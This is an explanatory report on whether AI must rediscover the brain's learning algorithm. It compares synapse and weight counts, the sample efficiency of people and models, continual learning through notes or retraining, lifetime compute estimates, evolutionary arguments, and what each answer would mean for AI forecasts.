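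Hinton's comparison is about how much knowledge fits into each connection, not about sample efficiency. The difference becomes clear if we divide connections by experience. A person who is 32 years old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁴ synapses ÷ 10⁹ seconds = 100,000 synapses per second of life

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so take a model with 10¹² weights that trains on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens:

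1.5 × 10¹³ tokens ÷ 10¹² weights = 15 tokens per weight

The person has a huge number of connections for each moment of experience, while the model has to fit many tokens into each weight, so they face different learning problems. In the two-input network used earlier to explain replay, one experience required an output of 2 when both inputs were 1. Any two weights that add up to 2 would work, so the learner's biases determine which pair it learns. If the same two weights must fit a thousand varied experiences, there may be no perfect solution, and the learner has to find the pair with the smallest average error.

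The brain and backpropagation may each suit the conditions they learn in. Experience is scarce and sometimes dangerous for animals, so they benefit from learning as much as possible from every event. The brain also has plenty of synapses, so it can spread its memories out and reduce interference between them. An AI company can get trillions of words fairly easily, but every extra weight adds computation for each token. Backpropagation suits these conditions because it can pack regularities from a lot of text into a limited number of weights through many small changes. Hinton's claim that backpropagation stores knowledge more densely and Sutskever's claim that people learn more from less data could therefore both be true.

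The contrast looks much smaller if we count everything a person sees. Yann LeCun's estimate of 2 million bytes per second through the optic nerves gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ bytes over 32 years, allowing for sleep. That is 13 bytes per synapse, compared with about 60 bytes of text per weight for the model. Most of what people see is repetitive, so the byte count probably overstates how much they have to learn from. Nobody knows by how much, and how different the two learning problems are depends on that.

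Synapses and weights may not be equivalent either. The Brighter Side of News' *Human brain cells may be far more powerful computers than scientists thought* describes a July 2026 study in which researchers trained the same artificial network to imitate detailed simulations of 12 human and 12 rat neurons. The human neurons were harder to imitate, with an average complexity score of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the rat neurons. Sutskever had suggested that neurons might compute more than we think. If they do, counting synapses underestimates the brain's computing capacity, and matching human learning could take more hardware as well as better ideas.

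The number of connections alone seems unlikely to explain a human advantage in data efficiency of a thousandfold or more. For a fixed amount of text, Kim and colleagues' formula predicts that growing a network from 1.4 billion weights to 10¹⁴ would lower the loss only from 3.47 to 3.43. Even with ensembles added, the amount of text needed fell only about fivefold. However, extending the formula to a network the size of a brain is a huge extrapolation, and a different architecture could make better use of the extra weights.

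### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good experiment would give artificial learners the experience of a child and change one factor at a time. The existing recordings from children's head cameras cover too little of the day, but longer ones could supply the data. After training, each learner would be tested on a task that mattered to our ancestors, such as learning to recognise new faces, and on an invented form of arithmetic absent from the training data. The score would be the number of examples the learner needs to reach a set level of accuracy.

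| Explanation | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning principle | The learning rule | Fewer examples on both tests |
| Better objectives | Innate teaching signals during the child's experience | A large saving on faces, and a smaller one on arithmetic |
| Innate structure | The initial wiring | A saving on faces from specialised wiring, and on both tests from general-purpose biases |
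| Scale | The number of weights | A steady saving on both tests as the network grows |

If the original learner needs 1,000 examples on each of two tests and a new learning rule reduces both numbers to 100, that would support a better learning principle. If new wiring produces the same result, general-purpose innate structure would be the better explanation. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from the scores alone, so they have to keep everything else constant when they change the rule or the wiring. They should also test combinations, because a learning rule might help only in a large network, or an objective only with suitable wiring. Two versions each of the learning rule, objective, wiring and network size give 16 combinations.

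Research on the visual cortex shows why this control matters. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023), the best models matched a mouse's neural responses 90% as well as another mouse's responses did, compared with 56% for an older model trained on labelled images. The better models learned without labels, but they were also shallower and used lower-resolution images, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the objective. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) comes closer to isolating the objective's effect because some of the models it compares have matched architecture and training data. However, it measures how well a model predicts brain activity, while the experiment proposed here would have to measure how quickly the model learns.

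Simulations can test only the ingredients people have already thought of. Even if none of the known learning rules saved much data, the brain could still use an unknown one that does. Experiments on animals avoid this problem because an animal's brain uses its real learning rule, whether or not anyone has identified it. Researchers could, for example, silence the innate face detector in the superior colliculus of young monkeys while the rest of the visual system continues to work. If that detector trains the cortex, these monkeys should learn about faces more slowly than other monkeys, even when they see as many faces. The researchers would have to track where the monkeys look, because the detector probably also draws their eyes to faces, and without it they might see fewer of them.

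## Whether AI has to rediscover the brain's learning algorithm

Even if the brain has a better learning rule than backpropagation, AI companies may manage without it. The case for a long wait rests on four premises:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, needs some ability that people have and today's systems lack.
2. That ability comes from the brain's learning rule.
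3. Existing methods can neither acquire the ability nor replace it.
4. The rule is hard to find.

All four premises have to be true for the argument to hold. If someone gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. So they can find every step likely and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. Someone who rejects the argument could still expect a long wait, for example because they think the missing ability depends on something other than a learning rule.

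### Who thinks something is missing

Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, doubts that large language models will scale to true general intelligence. According to Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, Byrnes expects AI researchers to end up with roughly the design that evolution found. Its learning subsystem would never stop learning, and it would simulate the results of actions before taking them. Marblestone sees a large overlap between this design and Yann LeCun's proposal for human-level AI, which isn't a large language model either.

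Byrnes and LeCun both think AI lacks an important ability, but their proposals mostly concern the architecture and the objective. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes modules that engineers could train with backpropagation, as they do now. Someone could agree with both that language models are a dead end and still expect backpropagation to train the systems that replace them.

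Benjamin Grewe, a professor of neuroinformatics in Zurich, wants a new learning rule. Before the University of Zurich's 2026 BrainFair, he told Roger Nickl in *How AI Can Learn Better* that the field has to move away from backpropagation. He objects that training adjusts every parameter for every task, whereas people use only a small part of the brain for most tasks. He compares today's networks to a car engine in which each part performs every function, so a mechanic couldn't replace one part without changing the whole engine.

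Grewe's group trains networks with local rules inspired by pyramidal cells. In one test, the networks predict how several bodies move under each other's gravity. Grewe reports that conventional networks often fail at this when a body is removed, while his networks learn separate modules for gravity and for the individual bodies and can recombine them.

That would be a valuable ability, but a division of labour is a feature of the architecture. AI companies already use backpropagation to train mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only a few specialised parts. The parts that a token skips get no gradient from it. The specialised parts may not correspond to concepts as neat as gravity, so Grewe could still be right that his rule produces better modules. Training the same modular network with backpropagation would test this. He says his systems are at an early stage.

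Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thinks a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel predicts that within a decade or two there will be human-like AI systems that can copy and merge what they learn. Grewe expects that in five to ten years AI will explain complex situations at least as well as people do.

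The people most certain that something is missing don't expect it to take very long to find. Sutskever and Grewe are both working on a replacement, so they have inside knowledge but also an incentive to be optimistic.

### Reasons to think AI can do without it

Hinton has said that AI may become smarter than people before anyone understands how the brain works, according to Analytics India Magazine's *AI Likely to Outsmart Us Before We Decode the Brain*. One of his reasons is that digital networks can make copies of themselves and share what each copy learns.

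Copying a model can make up for its poor sample efficiency. Suppose a person learns a job in six months and a model needs 100 times as much experience, or 50 years. A hundred copies that pool their weight changes could collect that experience in six months, and a thousand copies could do it in 18 days. The model would still learn less from each experience than the person does, but that may not matter to its owner.

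This works only if there are 50 years of useful experience to collect. Thousands of copies can write software or answer customers at the same time, but extra copies don't help an assistant learn one manager's habits, because there is only one manager to learn from.

Sutskever thinks a value function helps people learn, but he told Patel that anything AI can do with one it can also do without one, "just more slowly". So an ability can give people a real advantage even if AI doesn't need it.

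The recent history of AI is also evidence that it doesn't have to rediscover the brain's learning algorithm. Zador, Richards and 25 colleagues, including LeCun, Bengio and Lillicrap, argued in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that accelerating progress in AI requires investment in research that combines it with neuroscience. AI then advanced very quickly, mostly without new ideas from neuroscience. According to The Transmitter, the two fields had already begun to separate. Brain-inspired recurrent networks seemed the way forward for speech and language until the transformer appeared in 2017.

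David Sussillo, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, has worked in both neuroscience and AI, including almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. In the interview *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, Sussillo (2026) discusses how the fields diverged and where they might meet again. According to a caption in the interview, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still have something to offer AI in the long term.

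AI researchers could also arrive at the brain's methods without studying the brain. *The promise of NeuroAI* quotes the neuroscientist Sam Gershman, who observed in 2024 that algorithms designed for engineering problems often turn out to be good models of the brain. For example, an electrical engineer developed the Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements, and neuroscientists later adopted it. If the brain does have a better learning rule, AI researchers might find it before neuroscientists recognise it in the brain.

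Results from 2026 make it hard to argue that AI needs human-like learning to do difficult intellectual work. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Long software tasks show a similar trend. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, roughly the limit of what METR's tests can measure reliably. Nothing public suggests that either company trained its model without backpropagation.

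In mathematics and software, though, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can give a model an enormous amount of practice with clear feedback. Most jobs don't offer that kind of practice. The results in these fields are strong evidence that AI can master hard skills without the brain's learning rule, but weaker evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar job from a few months of vague feedback.

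### Continual learning

People most often name learning on the job as the ability AI still lacks. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in June 2025 Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect a solution within a few years. That August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That prediction is hard to score because a model that remembers users' preferences would satisfy some people but not others.

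Sutskever points out that no person knows how to do every job. He imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows rather little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. On this view, an AI system that learned as people do could be transformative before it had learned much.

But he doesn't think memory is the whole problem. He described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when asked to fix that one, it brings back the first. Both bugs are in the conversation, so the model is failing in judgement, and a better long-term memory would not fix that. He said this in November 2025, and models have since become much better at long software tasks.

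The simplest way to imitate continual learning with existing methods is to let the model keep notes. *When Memories Get Good* argues that notes will make models fairly good at this over 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough. The essay treats notes as much the same as compaction, in which a model summarises its work when its prompt is nearly full and continues from the summary.

Suppose a model reads and writes 50,000 words, or about 67,000 tokens, in a working day. A prompt with room for a million tokens fills up in 15 days. If the model condenses each day to 1,000 tokens of notes, a year of 250 working days takes up a quarter of the prompt. But every evening the model has to choose the right 1,000 tokens before it's clear what will matter next month. It also has to use them at the right times. In the essay's example, Claude ignored a saved note about apples, while Kimi, a model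 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, always brought it up.

Notes are good for facts, such as which customers pay late, but worse for skills that people can't easily put into words. An inspector who has looked at thousands of welds notices flaws that a beginner would miss even with a page of instructions.

A company can store skills in a model's weights by retraining it. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a plan in which Anthropic trains a new model every month on successful sessions from Claude Code, its programming tool. According to the essay, this could produce very powerful coding agents, but it would not be continual learning.

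That seems right as a matter of definition, but a forecaster needs to know whether it would be good enough. With monthly retraining, the average delay between a lesson and the start of training on it is about 15 days. That delay is tolerable for programming skills, which are useful to millions of customers. Monthly retraining doesn't help a firm whose methods are private or unlike anyone else's, because those lessons don't belong in a shared model.

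The firm could train its own copy of the model every night on the day's work. Byrnes discusses something like this in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He mainly argues that a model can't acquire people's ability to keep learning by imitating what they write, however large its prompt. When a commenter sketched a system that retrains itself, Byrnes replied that the learning would then come from a program that gathers data and runs gradient descent in a loop. He left open whether such a system could work.

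Imitation may well be unable to produce continual learning, but gradient descent in a loop is also an existing method, and backpropagation would supply its gradients. If nightly training works, AI can learn continually without a new learning rule.

One day supplies little data, which makes this difficult. A person may need only one correction to stop making a mistake. A weight change large enough to store that correction could damage other knowledge, and a smaller one might have no effect. Engineers can reduce the damage by mixing in old examples. They can also keep the correction in the notes until there are enough similar cases to train on. This arrangement resembles the one proposed by the theory of complementary learning systems, with the notes acting as the hippocampus and the weights as the neocortex.

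It is therefore too early to rule out replacing continual learning with existing methods. Marblestone reports that many AI researchers don't think continual learning is necessary, because a large enough model might already know what it needs. But every workplace has facts that no training data contains, so a combination of notes and retraining is more plausible for most jobs. These substitutes look weakest for skills that are hard to describe, specific to one place and rarely practised.

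### How much computing a human lifetime takes

Another argument for a missing algorithm is based on comparing how much computing brains and machines use. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance. Assuming 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second at each, and ten operations to represent each spike's effect gives that figure.

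Over the 10⁹ seconds that a 32-year-old has lived, this rate adds up to:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 and that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4. These are 20 and 500 times the computing a human brain does in a lifetime. If 500 lifetimes of computing don't produce a system that learns as well as a person, the reason must be the method rather than a shortage of hardware.

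The inference depends heavily on the first number, and Carlsmith's count of spikes and synapses gave a range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

| Operations per second to match a brain | Operations in 32 years | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |

If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, GPT-4's training used only a fifth of the computation a brain does in a lifetime, and too little computing power could easily explain its weaknesses. Grok 4's training used five lifetimes' worth, which isn't much extra for a system that also had to learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Sutskever suspects that neurons may compute more than researchers think, which would make the 10¹⁷ figure more plausible.

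Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough given the right software, so his figure assumes that the algorithm is already known. It also covers only one life and leaves out the computing that evolution did, in effect, by testing earlier brains. Even a reliable 500-fold excess would show only that the brain uses its computing better, which could be due to its architecture or objectives as easily as its learning rule.

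### What evolution implies about the difficulty

Evolution produced the brain's learning rule by blind trial and error. This suggests that intelligent engineers could find the rule too, but it tells us little about how long they would need.

Mammals have had a neocortex for about 200 million years, and its basic structure is similar in mice and people. If its learning rule is equally old, mice have it too, so the rule alone can't explain what is special about people. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only 6 or 7 million years ago, and our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size during the last 3 million years. Larger brains, longer childhoods and language presumably explain most of what is special about people. The rule would then be one requirement among several, and AI may already have an adequate substitute for it.

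The earliest nervous systems are more than 500 million years old, and the neocortex appeared about 300 million years after them. That gap doesn't show that the cortical learning rule was hard to find, because fossils don't preserve learning rules and the rule may be far older than the neocortex. Crows learn impressively without a mammalian neocortex, and the ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago. Either their common ancestor already had a good rule or evolution found one at least twice, in which case a good rule is probably easier to find than the gap suggests.

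The genome also provides mixed evidence. Its 750 megabytes have to describe the whole body, so the description of the learning rule must be fairly short. A short description leaves less to discover, but it can still be hard to find. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are 1,000 bits long, far more than anyone could test. Backpropagation takes only a few lines to write down, yet it became popular about 40 years after McCulloch and Pitts described their artificial neurons. Evolution also had to work with whatever cells could do, so the easiest rule for evolution to find may not be the easiest for an engineer to find.

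Our own existence is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence evolves easily, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose intelligent life evolves either on one suitable planet in ten or on one in a billion. In both cases, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. If the universe is large enough for that to happen somewhere, we should expect to find ourselves on such a planet whichever rate is true. We therefore can't infer from evolution's success on Earth which rate is more likely.

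Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, there are 100 million times as many planets with intelligent life as there would be if it evolved on one in a billion. They therefore take our existence as strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence that doesn't have this problem, such as octopuses and crows. These animals are not our ancestors, so people could have existed even if octopuses and crows had remained stupid. The intelligence of these animals suggests that at least some of the steps are not extremely unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the argument from evolution still largely holds in a probabilistic form. It supports the view that AI is possible much more strongly than it supports any particular date for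 AI.

### Whether automated research could find the rule

AI systems could help with the search by proposing learning rules, writing the code and running the tests. The problem suits them in one way, because each rule can be scored with a single number, such as how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

Early tests may also need little computing power. Sutskever told Patel that the researchers who built AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used only two graphics processors. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he reckons is equivalent to about two of today's. He thinks a lack of good ideas now limits progress more than a lack of computing power, since most companies are trying the same things.

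But results from small tests may not hold at larger scale. Feedback alignment matched backpropagation on handwritten digits but learned almost nothing on ImageNet. An automated search could also discard a rule that is mediocre in small networks but would do well in large ones.

Testing each learning rule on a full human lifetime of learning would take a lot of computing. The computing that trained Grok 4 would be enough for 500 such tests if a lifetime takes 10²⁴ operations, or five if it takes 10²⁶. At a thousandth of that scale, it would be enough for 500,000 or 5,000 tests, so a sensible search would try many rules in small networks and a few of the best in large ones.

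In Yang and colleagues' BabyLM entry, automated research has already slightly improved a data-efficient language model, but without changing backpropagation. Discovering a new learning rule would be a much larger step.

AI would have a harder time identifying the rule the brain uses, because that takes experiments on living animals. The mice in the MIT study needed two weeks to learn to rotate a grating. Faster software can improve the design and analysis of such an experiment, but it can't make the mice learn sooner. Automated research therefore seems more likely to find a rule as good as the brain's, which would be enough for AI, than to find out which rule the brain uses.

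Forecasters who expect automated research to shorten the search for the brain's learning rule should also be less confident that transformative AI depends on finding it. If today's methods can produce an AI system capable of such an original discovery, they have already automated some of the most valuable work people do.

### How the answers change forecasts

Evidence about the brain's learning rule would change AI forecasts less than the LessWrong essay at the start of the report suggests. If experiments showed that the cortex approximates backpropagation, there would be less reason to expect an undiscovered rule. But people would still learn language from far fewer words than machines do, and AI might still need the objectives or innate structure responsible for that. If the cortex turned out to use a different rule, forecasts should move later only if that rule also learned better than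 backpropagation in fair tests.

| What turns out to be true | Likely effect on forecasts |
|---|---|
| Existing methods can replace the missing ability | No delay from the brain's rule, and fairly steady progress |
| The ability comes from objectives or innate structure | Some delay for research, after which backpropagation can train the result |
| AI needs a new rule that is easy to find | A short delay, then possibly a sudden jump |
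| AI needs a new rule that is hard to find | A long and unpredictable delay, then possibly a larger jump |

An average can obscure this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 24% chance that all four premises are true, in which case the search would add 20 years. The average delay is about five years, but the most likely outcome is no delay, with a substantial chance of a very long one.

A new rule could make progress abrupt because companies would already own the computers to exploit it, and the longer the search took, the more computers they would own. If the rule let a network learn as much as an adult from one lifetime of computing, the computing that trained Grok 4 could train 500 such networks if each ran at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or five at 10¹⁷. Copies of a network could then learn different jobs at the same time and merge what they had learned. Patel thinks this could make a system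 superintelligent in practice even if it never improved its own software.

The need to learn on the job would slow the jump down. Sutskever's 15-year-old still has to spend time in a workplace before becoming a good doctor, and a hospital doesn't run faster because its trainee is an AI system. Sutskever also expects competitors to follow the first company that succeeds. That company wouldn't have to reveal its method, but he thinks seeing its product would be enough to convince others that a different approach was possible and start them looking for it.
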